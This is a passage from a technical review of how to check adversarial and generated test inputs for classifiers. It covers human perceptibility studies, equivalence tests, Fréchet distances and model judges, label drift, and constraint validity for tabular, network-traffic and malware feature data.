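Sinvad's house numbers are the clearest case of images that look real but have the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella left out 26 of the 100 images because the two assessors disagreed about whether they were valid. People accepted 67 of the remaining 74 (about 90%) as house numbers, but saw a 5 in only 9% of those. So about six of the 100 apparent errors had a confirmed label.

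The generators may not have caused all of the loss on SVHN. The photographs are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread unaltered ones too. The comparison has no row for unaltered house numbers, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Adversarial images can also keep their label without always looking real. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects, and their majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. When workers had to say whether images were real or generated, they called only 74.3% of one kind of adversarial image real, and 70.8% of another. For images from the same generator that no attack had altered, the figure was 74.7%, so the attack lowered the rate by at most four points and the rest of the shortfall came from the generator.

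### How SCOOTER measures visible changes

The most careful study of whether people notice adversarial changes is SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that show exactly one ImageNet object, have no watermarks or filters, and are easy for the attacked classifier to label. That classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

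The study tested six attacks. Three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colouring network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours from a library of real scenes. The other three use diffusion models: DiffAttack, ACA and the method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, which the study calls AdvPP.

Participants came from Prolific, an online service for recruiting study participants, and received £9 an hour for a task of about 18 minutes. It had four parts:

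1. **Colour vision.** Participants had to read all five test plates correctly, including one with no digit on it.
2. **Comprehension.** After a short explanation, they had to find the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these changes by hand in a photo editor, to avoid training people to spot a particular attack.
3. **Rating.** Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
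4. **Attention.** Among these were three badly corrupted images and three with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded.

In total, 346 people passed, out of 599 or 673 recruits, depending on which published counts you add up. The colour-vision test removed 104, although all of them had reported normal colour vision. Many had never chosen the answer "I don't see a digit", which suggests that they weren't paying attention. Without this screening, careless answers would have made real and altered images seem harder to tell apart, and the attacks would have looked better.

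### Why a non-significant difference proves little

If a few people rate real and altered images and their ratings show no significant difference, the images may still be distinguishable. An ordinary significance test assumes that the average ratings are equal, and a small study may have too little data to reject that assumption even when the difference is large.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. Let $\Delta = \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}$ be the gap between the average ratings. The researcher assumes that the gap is larger than some margin in one direction or the other, and has to reject both possibilities:

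$$\Delta < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta > 0.2 .$$

This procedure, called two one-sided tests, succeeds at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree.

| Measured gap | Standard error | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | No (p = 0.23) | −0.11 to 0.71 | Not shown |
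| 0.05 | 0.05 | No (p = 0.32) | −0.03 to 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes (p < 0.001) | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes |

The study with a gap of 0.30 found no significant difference, but the true gap could easily be 0.7. The study with a gap of 0.10 found a real difference that is too small to matter under the chosen margin.

To choose the margin, Fazlija and colleagues drew random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments, 50 million times for each attack. The average rating of real photographs varied by at most about 0.2 around its centre, so they treated a gap of that size as normal fluctuation. The margin is therefore based on the noise in their study rather than on what an attacker needs to avoid detection. An average gap of 0.2 could mean that people rate nine altered images in ten like real ones and the tenth two points lower, so an attacker who can't risk being exposed once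 in ten attempts would need a stricter margin.

### All six attacks failed the test

| Attack | Attack success | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

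Even the smallest gap, 1.11 for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin. AdvPP's rating of −0.52 can't be compared with a rating from another study without each study's rating for real photographs, because that rating also varies. People rated the same collection of photographs 0.92 or higher in four experiments but only 0.59 in the one with AdvPP. AdvPP's changes were harder to spot, so participants became less sure about every image, and they took about 24 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

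Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that a difference exists. Fazlija and colleagues write as if it did, but their conclusion is sound because the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for all six attacks. A reversed test, which assumes a gap of at most 0.2, would therefore reject that assumption with a p-value close to zero.

A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, was designed to transfer from other networks while changing each image as little as possible. It fooled the classifier with 108 of the 2,966 photographs, or 3.6%. Another 50 participants rated these images −0.52 on average and real ones 0.49. The gap of 1.01 is slightly smaller than for AdvPP but still about five times the margin.

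Fazlija and colleagues conclude that attack success does not go together with imperceptibility. In their data, the more successful of the six main attacks even tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.71). Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but a tester who sees only a high success rate has reason to check what the images look like.

The study doesn't show that people would notice these attacks in every setting. A robust classifier may force an attack to make larger changes. The colours produced by NCF and cAdv were more conspicuous here than in the sample images of the papers that introduced them, possibly because the networks attacked in those papers were weaker or the samples were chosen to look good. Participants also knew they were looking for modified images, and the instructions showed them typical signs, such as unusually sharp edges. Someone glancing at a picture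 for another purpose would probably notice less. Most participants were young, with a median age of 29, and the study didn't control which screens they used.

A more serious gap for robustness testing is that participants never said what the images showed. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues requires people to give the altered image the same label as the original, but the ratings don't test this. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs the researchers describe as "entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their original input image". Some of the images in its 42.8% may no longer show the original object. The study also left out images made from scratch, so its results don't cover the GAN-generated digits, faces and cars of the earlier experiments.

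### Automatic realism scores

Most papers on unrestricted attacks replace human ratings with automatic scores. The commonest is a Fréchet distance. A network first turns every image into a list of features. The researcher then fits a Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the altered images, with means $m_r, m_a$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_a$, and computes

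$$\|m_r - m_a\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big) .$$

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID takes its features from an Inception network, while Fazlija and colleagues used DINOv2. The next table shows their results beside the human ratings. The kernel distance also compares two collections, and for both distances lower is better. TOPIQ scores each altered image against its original, and the last column gives the rank correlation of these scores with the human ratings. The image counts follow from the success rates.

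| Attack | Human rating | Images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | −0.06 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.27 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.14 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

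The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in the exact reverse of the order people gave them. NCF, which people found the most obviously modified, has by far the best score. It also came first when Fazlija and colleagues combined the rankings from eight automatic measures. NCF got 31 points out of 40, while AdvPP got 17 and ACA got 11.

Sample size probably explains part of this reversal. Fréchet distances come out too high when there are few images, and AdvPP had only 241. Those images came from a small subset of the 2,966 photographs, so they would differ from the full set even without editing, whereas NCF altered nearly all the photographs. The usual estimate of the kernel distance does not have the same small-sample bias, and it ranks SemanticAdv and AdvPP best, as people did. But it still ranks NCF ahead of ACA and DiffAttack. A fairer comparison would use the same number of images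 for every attack, compare each attack's images with their own originals, and report the distance between two random sets of real photographs as a baseline.

Such a distance compares only pictures, so no correction of this kind would make it sensitive to labels. If a generator made perfect 3s and 8s but swapped their labels, its Fréchet distance from the real digits would be zero.

Scores for single images avoid the sample-size problem, but they don't follow people's judgments closely either. Of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tested, TOPIQ agreed with human ratings most consistently, but its correlation with them exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. Structural similarity, which several papers on diffusion attacks cite as evidence of quality, had a correlation of 0.07 on SemanticAdv, where most other measures did moderately well. Noise in the human ratings lowers some of these correlations,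 since each rated NCF image had fewer than two ratings on average. But noise can't explain the correlation of only 0.10 for AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each.

A measure that works on ordinary generated images may therefore fail on adversarial ones. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) found structural similarity promising on ordinary images, and found that LPIPS, a distance based on a network's features, agreed with people better than FID did. The evaluation of the Adversarial Scenario Attack has the same weakness. Song, Go and Jung report a DINOv2 similarity to the originals of 0.95 or 0.96 for NCF, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for their own method. NCF also has the better FID, so it looks very natural on both scores. Its changes may have been milder against their classifiers, but nobody could tell that from the scores.

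Another kind of automatic check tries to decide whether a single image belongs to the data's distribution. Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from the classifier's training data, it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, and the validator rejects an image if the reconstruction is bad enough. The two agreed with people about validity 78% of the time overall, but they made errors in both directions:

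- They accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, because many had a background that wasn't fully black. People accepted 81%.
- They accepted all 20 of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures. The two human assessors agreed on only ten of these, and said that four of the ten showed no real object.
- They accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, including those that had turned into another digit.

The ImageNet result may occur because an autoencoder trained on so many different photographs learns textures and edges from which it can reconstruct almost anything, including a meaningless mixture of parts.

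### Multimodal models as judges

A model that accepts images can answer the same questions as a person at much lower cost. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o costs $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. It gave negative ratings to 94.7% of NCF's images and to between 88% and 91% of those from cAdv, SemanticAdv and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. People also found the images from these last two diffusion attacks hardest to tell from real photographs.

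Given these error rates, GPT-4o is more useful for rejecting images than for approving them. It seldom gave a real photograph a poor rating, so a poor rating is good evidence of a visible change. A good rating is only weak evidence that there is no visible change, since most of AdvPP's images would pass. A tester could use such a model to discard the worst images before paying people to look at the rest.

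GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better judges. Two tests from 2026 give mixed evidence. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a multimodal model's ratings of generated images with human ratings on four criteria. The rank correlations ranged from 0.57 for coherence to 0.70 for how well the image matched its prompt, about as high as the correlations between people. But the model agreed with people about visible flaws less than they agreed with each other, and it was too lenient about unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. Matching an image to its prompt is close to checking its label, so models may be better at checking labels than at spotting modifications. These results may not carry over to attacks, because the test used ordinary generated images and an attack selects images that confuse a vision system.

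*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two judges who agree on 80% of images when chance alone would give 60% have a kappa of $(0.8 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$. The study did not compare the jury with people, and it recommends the method mainly for ranking alternatives. Even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were right, because models trained on similar data can miss the same flaws.

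Errors caused by the order in which a model sees two images are easy to reduce. In *VLIC* (2025), a study of image compression, a model compares two versions of a picture with the original and returns a number from −5 to 5, negative if the first version is closer. The study runs each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the model scores whichever version comes first as closer and returns −2 both times, the two answers favor each version equally and the result is a tie.

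When the model that judges the images also guides the attack, as in the Adversarial Scenario Attack, the final check has to come from people, or at least from a model that wasn't used in the search.

### Label drift

Label drift occurs when the picture changes class along with the classifier's prediction. Suppose a tester asks a generator for 100 images of a 3, and the attacked classifier gives 90 of them another label. The reported attack success rate is 90%. The tester then asks people what the images show, and they confirm a 3 in only 60 of those 90. The full results might look like this:

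| What people see | Classifier says "3" | Classifier says something else |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 9 | 60 |
| The same other digit as the classifier | – | 18 |
| A different digit from the classifier's | 1 | 5 |
| No clear digit | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

In the 18 images that people and the classifier both labeled as the same digit other than 3, the classifier was right and the intended label was wrong. Seven images have no correct answer. The confirmed success rate is therefore 60 out of 100 attempts, and 67% of the apparent errors are real errors on a 3. The classifier got 60 of the 69 images that do show a 3 wrong, or 87%.

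The 60% is the attack's yield, and the 87% is the classifier's error rate on the valid images the attack produces. The six images in the "different digit" row are also mistakes, including one where the classifier gave the intended label, but they don't show the weakness the tester was looking for.

Images that don't match their intended labels can be rare in a generator's output but common among the classifier's apparent errors. Suppose 2% of a generator's images show the wrong digit and the classifier errs on 1% of the others. Of 1,000 images, 20 show the wrong digit and about 10 are real errors. If the classifier reads those 20 correctly, its answers disagree with their labels, so they make up two thirds of the apparent errors. A random sample of the generator's output would show about 98% label agreement, so the tester has to check the apparent errors themselves.

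Human labels for such images are also less certain. *Defuse* (2021) compared annotators' votes on generated digits and house numbers, and found slightly lower agreement on images from regions where the classifier errs. A majority vote can hide this disagreement. If each annotator has a 60% chance of seeing the intended digit, at least three out of five will choose it 68% of the time, but all five will choose it only 8% of the time. In the latent search by Song and colleagues, all five annotators agreed on only about half of the images.

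Stronger attacks make images more likely to drift away from natural ones. *NatADiff* (2025) reports that too much guidance from the classifier can cause this, and that its developers raised the strength for each classifier until the attack succeeded. A tester who tunes an attack this way should repeat the label check at the final setting, since labels that were correct at a lower strength may no longer be correct.

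### A checking procedure

The checks below put the label before realism, because an image with the wrong label can't count as an error however natural it looks.

1. **Measure the base error rate.** Run the classifier on real images of the same classes, and on images that the generator or editor makes without an attack. If it errs on 3% of real images and 8% of unattacked generated ones, five points come from the generator. For an attack that starts from a particular image, also record whether the classifier got that image right. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, stop the search if the classifier already misreads the starting image. This keeps existing errors out of the success rate, but the tester should still report how many there were.

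2. **Have people label the images blind.** Draw a random sample from all attempts, including those that didn't fool the classifier, and mix in real images and unattacked generated ones. Annotators shouldn't know which images are which, what the intended label is or what the classifier said. Use at least five annotators per image, attention checks, and an answer for images that fit no class. With 1,000 classes nobody can read a full list, so Riccio and Tonella offered the intended class, the classifier's answer, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Adding a few similar classes would make the intended one less obvious. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also asks annotators whether their confidence is low or higher, which separates a firm answer from a guess. Nobody should see the original before labelling the altered version,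 because it gives the answer away.

3. **Rate realism separately.** Use different people, since a question about modification would make the labelling group suspicious. Show real and altered images in random order, fix the margin in advance and run an equivalence test. For images made from scratch, compare them with real images of the same class and resolution. A Fréchet distance or a model judge can help to discard poor images early, but it can't replace these ratings.

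4. **Report success and validity together.** Give the number of attempts, the number that fooled the classifier and the number of those with a confirmed label, next to the base error rates. Add the label agreement on the real controls. If people give real images their official label only 95% of the time, 90% agreement on generated images is a small loss.

The labelling is affordable for most tests. SCOOTER's participants took six to eight seconds per image. At eight seconds, five people can each label 300 attacked images and 300 controls in under seven hours in total, which costs about £60 at £9 an hour before fees. If they confirm 67% of 300 misclassified images, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

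The results also have to be linked image by image. Suppose people confirm the label on 60 of 100 images that fool the classifier, and find 50 of the 100 realistic. The number that meet both conditions could be from 10 to 50. The averages for the aerial car images edited with ARWGAN similarly don't show how many images met every condition. Keeping one row per image, with the classifier's output, the votes and the realism ratings, lets anyone count them.

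## Keeping tables, network traffic and software valid

Like the 48-band spectra, rows of bank data and compiled programs are hard to judge by eye, but a computer can check them against rules. The parts of a loan record must add up to its total, a network packet must follow its protocol, and a program must run. An input that breaks such a rule is useless for testing robustness, even if it looks realistic, because the classifier would never receive it in use.

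### A total that no longer matches its parts

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, review 53 studies of attacks on tabular data. One of their examples is the rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. If a bank's classifier rejects an applicant who owes 100,000 and a generator lowers only the total, the altered record breaks this rule.

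| Row | Mortgage debt | Credit card debt | Total debt | Adds up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Generator's output | 90,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | No |
| Repaired by changing the total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Repaired by changing the mortgage | 70,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | Yes |

Each number in the generator's output is ordinary on its own, so a discriminator could easily miss that the total debt doesn't equal the sum of the individual debts. No applicant could have these values, so if the classifier approves the row, it hasn't misjudged a possible applicant. Recomputing the total restores the original row and undoes the attack. Lowering the mortgage to match the total keeps the attack, but the row then describes someone with less debt, and approving that person may be correct.

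A valid row can therefore still have the wrong label. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one cell and breaks no rule, but the bank would be right to reject the applicant the row now describes. Of the 53 studies in the review, 44 considered whether altered rows were feasible, but only 28 considered relations between columns. Eleven considered whether an expert would find the row plausible, and six considered whether it kept its original meaning.

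Kireev and colleagues, cited in the review, reject the label requirement for tables. They argue that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker reaches their goal with a feasible row, even if the true label changes. That definition suits a bank estimating its losses, but a tester measuring the classifier's errors still needs the true label.

### Feature vectors and real objects

A classifier for software or network traffic usually receives only a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this computation as $\varphi$, so an object $z$ has the features $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack changes $x$, and a problem-space attack changes $z$. For images the difference is small, because a tester can set each pixel directly. For software, $\varphi$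 usually can't be reversed, and a vector may not correspond to any working program.

For example, take a network connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. A feature-space attack might lower the average to 250 and leave the other two numbers alone. No connection fits that description, because 10 packets of 250 bytes make 2,500. A real connection that carried 5,000 bytes at that average would need 20 packets. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unrequested changes side-effect features. If the attack asks for a change $\delta$ and $T$ is the alteration of the real object, the result is

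$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. These can move the classifier's score in either direction, so a tester has to compute the features again from the altered object and classify those.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for the altered object:

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. In some settings, for instance, they can add to a program but not remove anything.
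2. **Preserved semantics.** The object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the tester chooses a set of automated tests that both versions must pass.
3. **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object must find it genuine.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive routine steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

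They prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints, though a feature-space attack doesn't guarantee a problem-space one. Feature-space analysis can therefore rule attacks out, because if no permitted vector fools the classifier, no permitted object will. A failed search alone doesn't prove that no such vector exists.

Attacks can succeed even when the altered input must be a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues modified Android apps so that they evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version hardened against such attacks.

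### Early GANs for malware and intrusion data

Many early attacks altered only feature vectors, not the underlying programs or network traffic. Hu and Tan's MalGAN, from 2017, represented a program as a list of the system functions it calls, and its generator could only add entries to that list. Hu and Tan tested detectors on the altered lists without rebuilding the programs. IDSGAN, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2018, similarly altered records of network connections, changing only features that its developers considered unimportant to the attack's malicious function.

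Limiting the generator in this way makes it more likely that a real object matches the generated features, but doesn't prove it. For example, an extra function call in a program needs valid arguments, which may change other features. If a detector catches 80% of the original records but only 8% of the altered ones, that drop applies to feature vectors. The share of real malicious connections that would evade the detector is still unknown, because the test didn't send any connections.

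Six studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues report an "evasion increase rate", which the review defines as the detection rate after the attack divided by the rate before it. That ratio falls as evasion rises, so to match its name, the evasion increase rate should be 1 minus the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 and the evasion increase rate is 0.9. Neither number accounts for whether the altered records are valid.

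*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of attacks on large pretrained models for tables, still treats every retained feature as changeable and enforces no rules about protocols, data types or relations between features. The paper states this openly, and its success rates are for feature vectors that may not correspond to valid records.

### How often generators break the rules

Even when no attack is involved, a tabular generator can produce mostly invalid rows. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained five generators on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 known constraints, and measured the share of generated rows that broke at least one constraint. The table shows four of the datasets. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, and GOGGLE learns a graph of the relations between columns.

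| Generator | Phishing addresses | Hospital patients | Loans | Home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 57.0% |
| TableGAN | 4.9% | 96.4% | 6.1% | 45.6% |
| CTGAN | 3.1% | 99.9% | 11.8% | 41.6% |
| TVAE | 3.0% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 55.5% |
| GOGGLE | 5.9% | 78.2% | 13.1% | 47.3% |

One of the hospital rules is that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading can't be below the lowest. The usual training objective doesn't require a generator's output to satisfy this rule exactly.

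The violation rate doesn't show how many constraints are broken, so *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) also lists the share of constraints that at least one row breaks and the average share broken per row. If every row breaks the same one of ten constraints, the violation rate is 100% and the other two measures are 10%. A tester can then look for a fault in that constraint or the columns it covers.

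Discarding invalid rows works only when they are fairly rare. At a violation rate $v$, a generator must make $1/(1-v)$ rows on average for each valid one, which is 5 at 80% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Adding a penalty for violations to the training loss is another option, but Stoian and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee valid rows.

They instead attach a repair layer to the generator. It processes the columns in a chosen order and moves each value $x_i$ by as little as possible into the range that the earlier columns allow:

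$$x_i' = \min\big(\max(x_i, l_i), u_i\big) ,$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest permitted values. In the debt example, processing the total last resets it to 100,000, while processing the mortgage last lowers the mortgage to 70,000. The layer brought every violation rate to zero and added almost no time to generation.

The layer enforces only the rules it is given, and its first version accepted only linear inequalities. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduced a new layer that handles either-or rules, such as a minimum house price that applies only in certain postcodes. Without repair, more than half the rows were invalid in 13 of 25 combinations of generator and dataset, and all five generators broke a rule in every row of the house-price data. The linear layer still left at least half the rows invalid in 5 combinations, while the new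 layer left no invalid rows in any of them.

### Generators compared with search attacks

*Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) turns four of these generators into attacks. As in AdvGAN, each generator receives a real row and learns to make small changes to it that alter the classifier's prediction. An output counts as a success only if it changes the prediction, stays within a distance limit and satisfies the constraints. The limit is 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.5 in a table caption, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

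Adding the repair layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases. The largest gain was on the home-equity data, where the attack based on a Wasserstein GAN went from 31% to 93% against one classifier. The paper gives no violation rates for the attacks, but at least 62% of that generator's outputs must have been invalid, because the layer changes only invalid rows and so all the additional successes came from them.

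Including the layer during training raised success in 37 cases. Using it only for repair after training did better than this in 20 cases, worse in 15 and the same in 13, so the printed rates don't support the paper's conclusion that including it during training is more successful. A tester can therefore start by adding the layer to a finished generator, which requires no retraining.

The next table gives success rates against TabTransformer, one of the three classifiers. CAPGD is a gradient attack adapted to constraints, and MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and selects candidate rows. The generator column shows the best of the three Wasserstein GAN versions for each dataset.

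| Data | Base error rate | CAPGD | MOEVA | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 9% | 59% | 85% | 60% |
| Hospital patients | 22% | 53% | 64% | 22% |
| Home-equity credit | 28% | 38% | 100% | 95% |
| Steel-plate faults | 35% | 46% | 74% | 54% |

MOEVA produced the highest or joint highest error rate in 9 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The generator came second on the home-equity and steel-plate data for all three classifiers, but on the hospital data it never raised the error rate above the base rate. The other three generators rarely raised it much above the base rate.

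Speed is the usual reason to prefer a generator. The Wasserstein GAN versions trained in 1 to 25 minutes and then produced their rows in at most 0.16 seconds. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not report times for the search attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a tester would save. The 2025 review concludes that most GAN-based attacks perform worse than the best gradient and search attacks, but it relies on this experiment, and the two papers have two authors in common.

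### Repairs and scores in newer work

Writing down every rule takes expert knowledge, so *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules from the data. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), the method finds the rules, perturbs the row, and then uses a logic solver to move the result back to a row that satisfies them. On phishing data, all the final rows complied with the extracted rules, and between 67.1% and 87.6% also fooled the classifier, depending on the perturbation method. With part of the constraint handling disabled, only 3.3% of the rows from ordinary PGD complied. The method can still mistake a chance pattern in the sample for a rule, which would exclude possible rows, or miss a real rule, which would let impossible rows through.

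Diffusion models don't keep table rows valid by themselves. *TabChange* (2026), which presents a method for changing one attribute of a record, tested a diffusion model for comparison. When that model changed a person's sex, it kept only 76.8% of rows on one dataset and 82.8% on another, because the other edits broke constraints. These edits weren't meant to fool a classifier. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports an attack with about a tenth of the constraint violation of the next-best method and a similar effect on accuracy. But it measures violation as a sum of squared errors, which can be tiny even when many rows are still invalid, for example because a debt total is off by one.

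Invalid rows can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied search attacks to an intrusion classifier. One attack, in its original form, changed 81.8% of predictions but put values as high as 247,739 in columns that may contain only 0 or 1. A version that corrected the data types afterwards changed 42.9%. The paper's tool discounts altered rows that lie far from the originals, which reduced the first figure to 0.12% and left the second unchanged.

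On the tool's scale from 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case robustness was 73 with the original attacks and 13 with the valid ones. Much of this gap comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tables that only the valid set included. Without A2PM, the same formula gives about 55 for the valid set. The discount is a poor substitute for a validity check because it penalises an invalid row only if the row is beyond a distance threshold. It is simpler to count every invalid row as a failure and report how many there were. Even the valid rows met only basic rules about data types, and Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work.

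### Weights on collected records

Reweighting avoids most of these problems because it uses only collected records. Barring recording errors, a record's total matches its parts, and its features come from a real connection or program. To catch those errors, a tester should also run the rule checks on the most heavily weighted records.

Reweighting can produce an impossible mix of records even when every record passes a validity check. Suppose a network log has one record for each request and one for its reply, and the classifier errs mostly on replies. Weights based on its errors could make replies 80% of the records, but this network can't produce more replies than requests. Giving each request and its reply the same weight fixes this. Limiting the size of the reweighting doesn't, because even a small shift can produce an impossible mix.

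Training a GAN on the weighted records also removes the guarantee that each individual row is valid. If the GAN generates a record halfway between two valid loan records, the debts still add up, because averaging preserves linear rules. But the midpoint between protocol numbers 6 (TCP) and 17 (UDP) is 11.5, which is not a protocol number.
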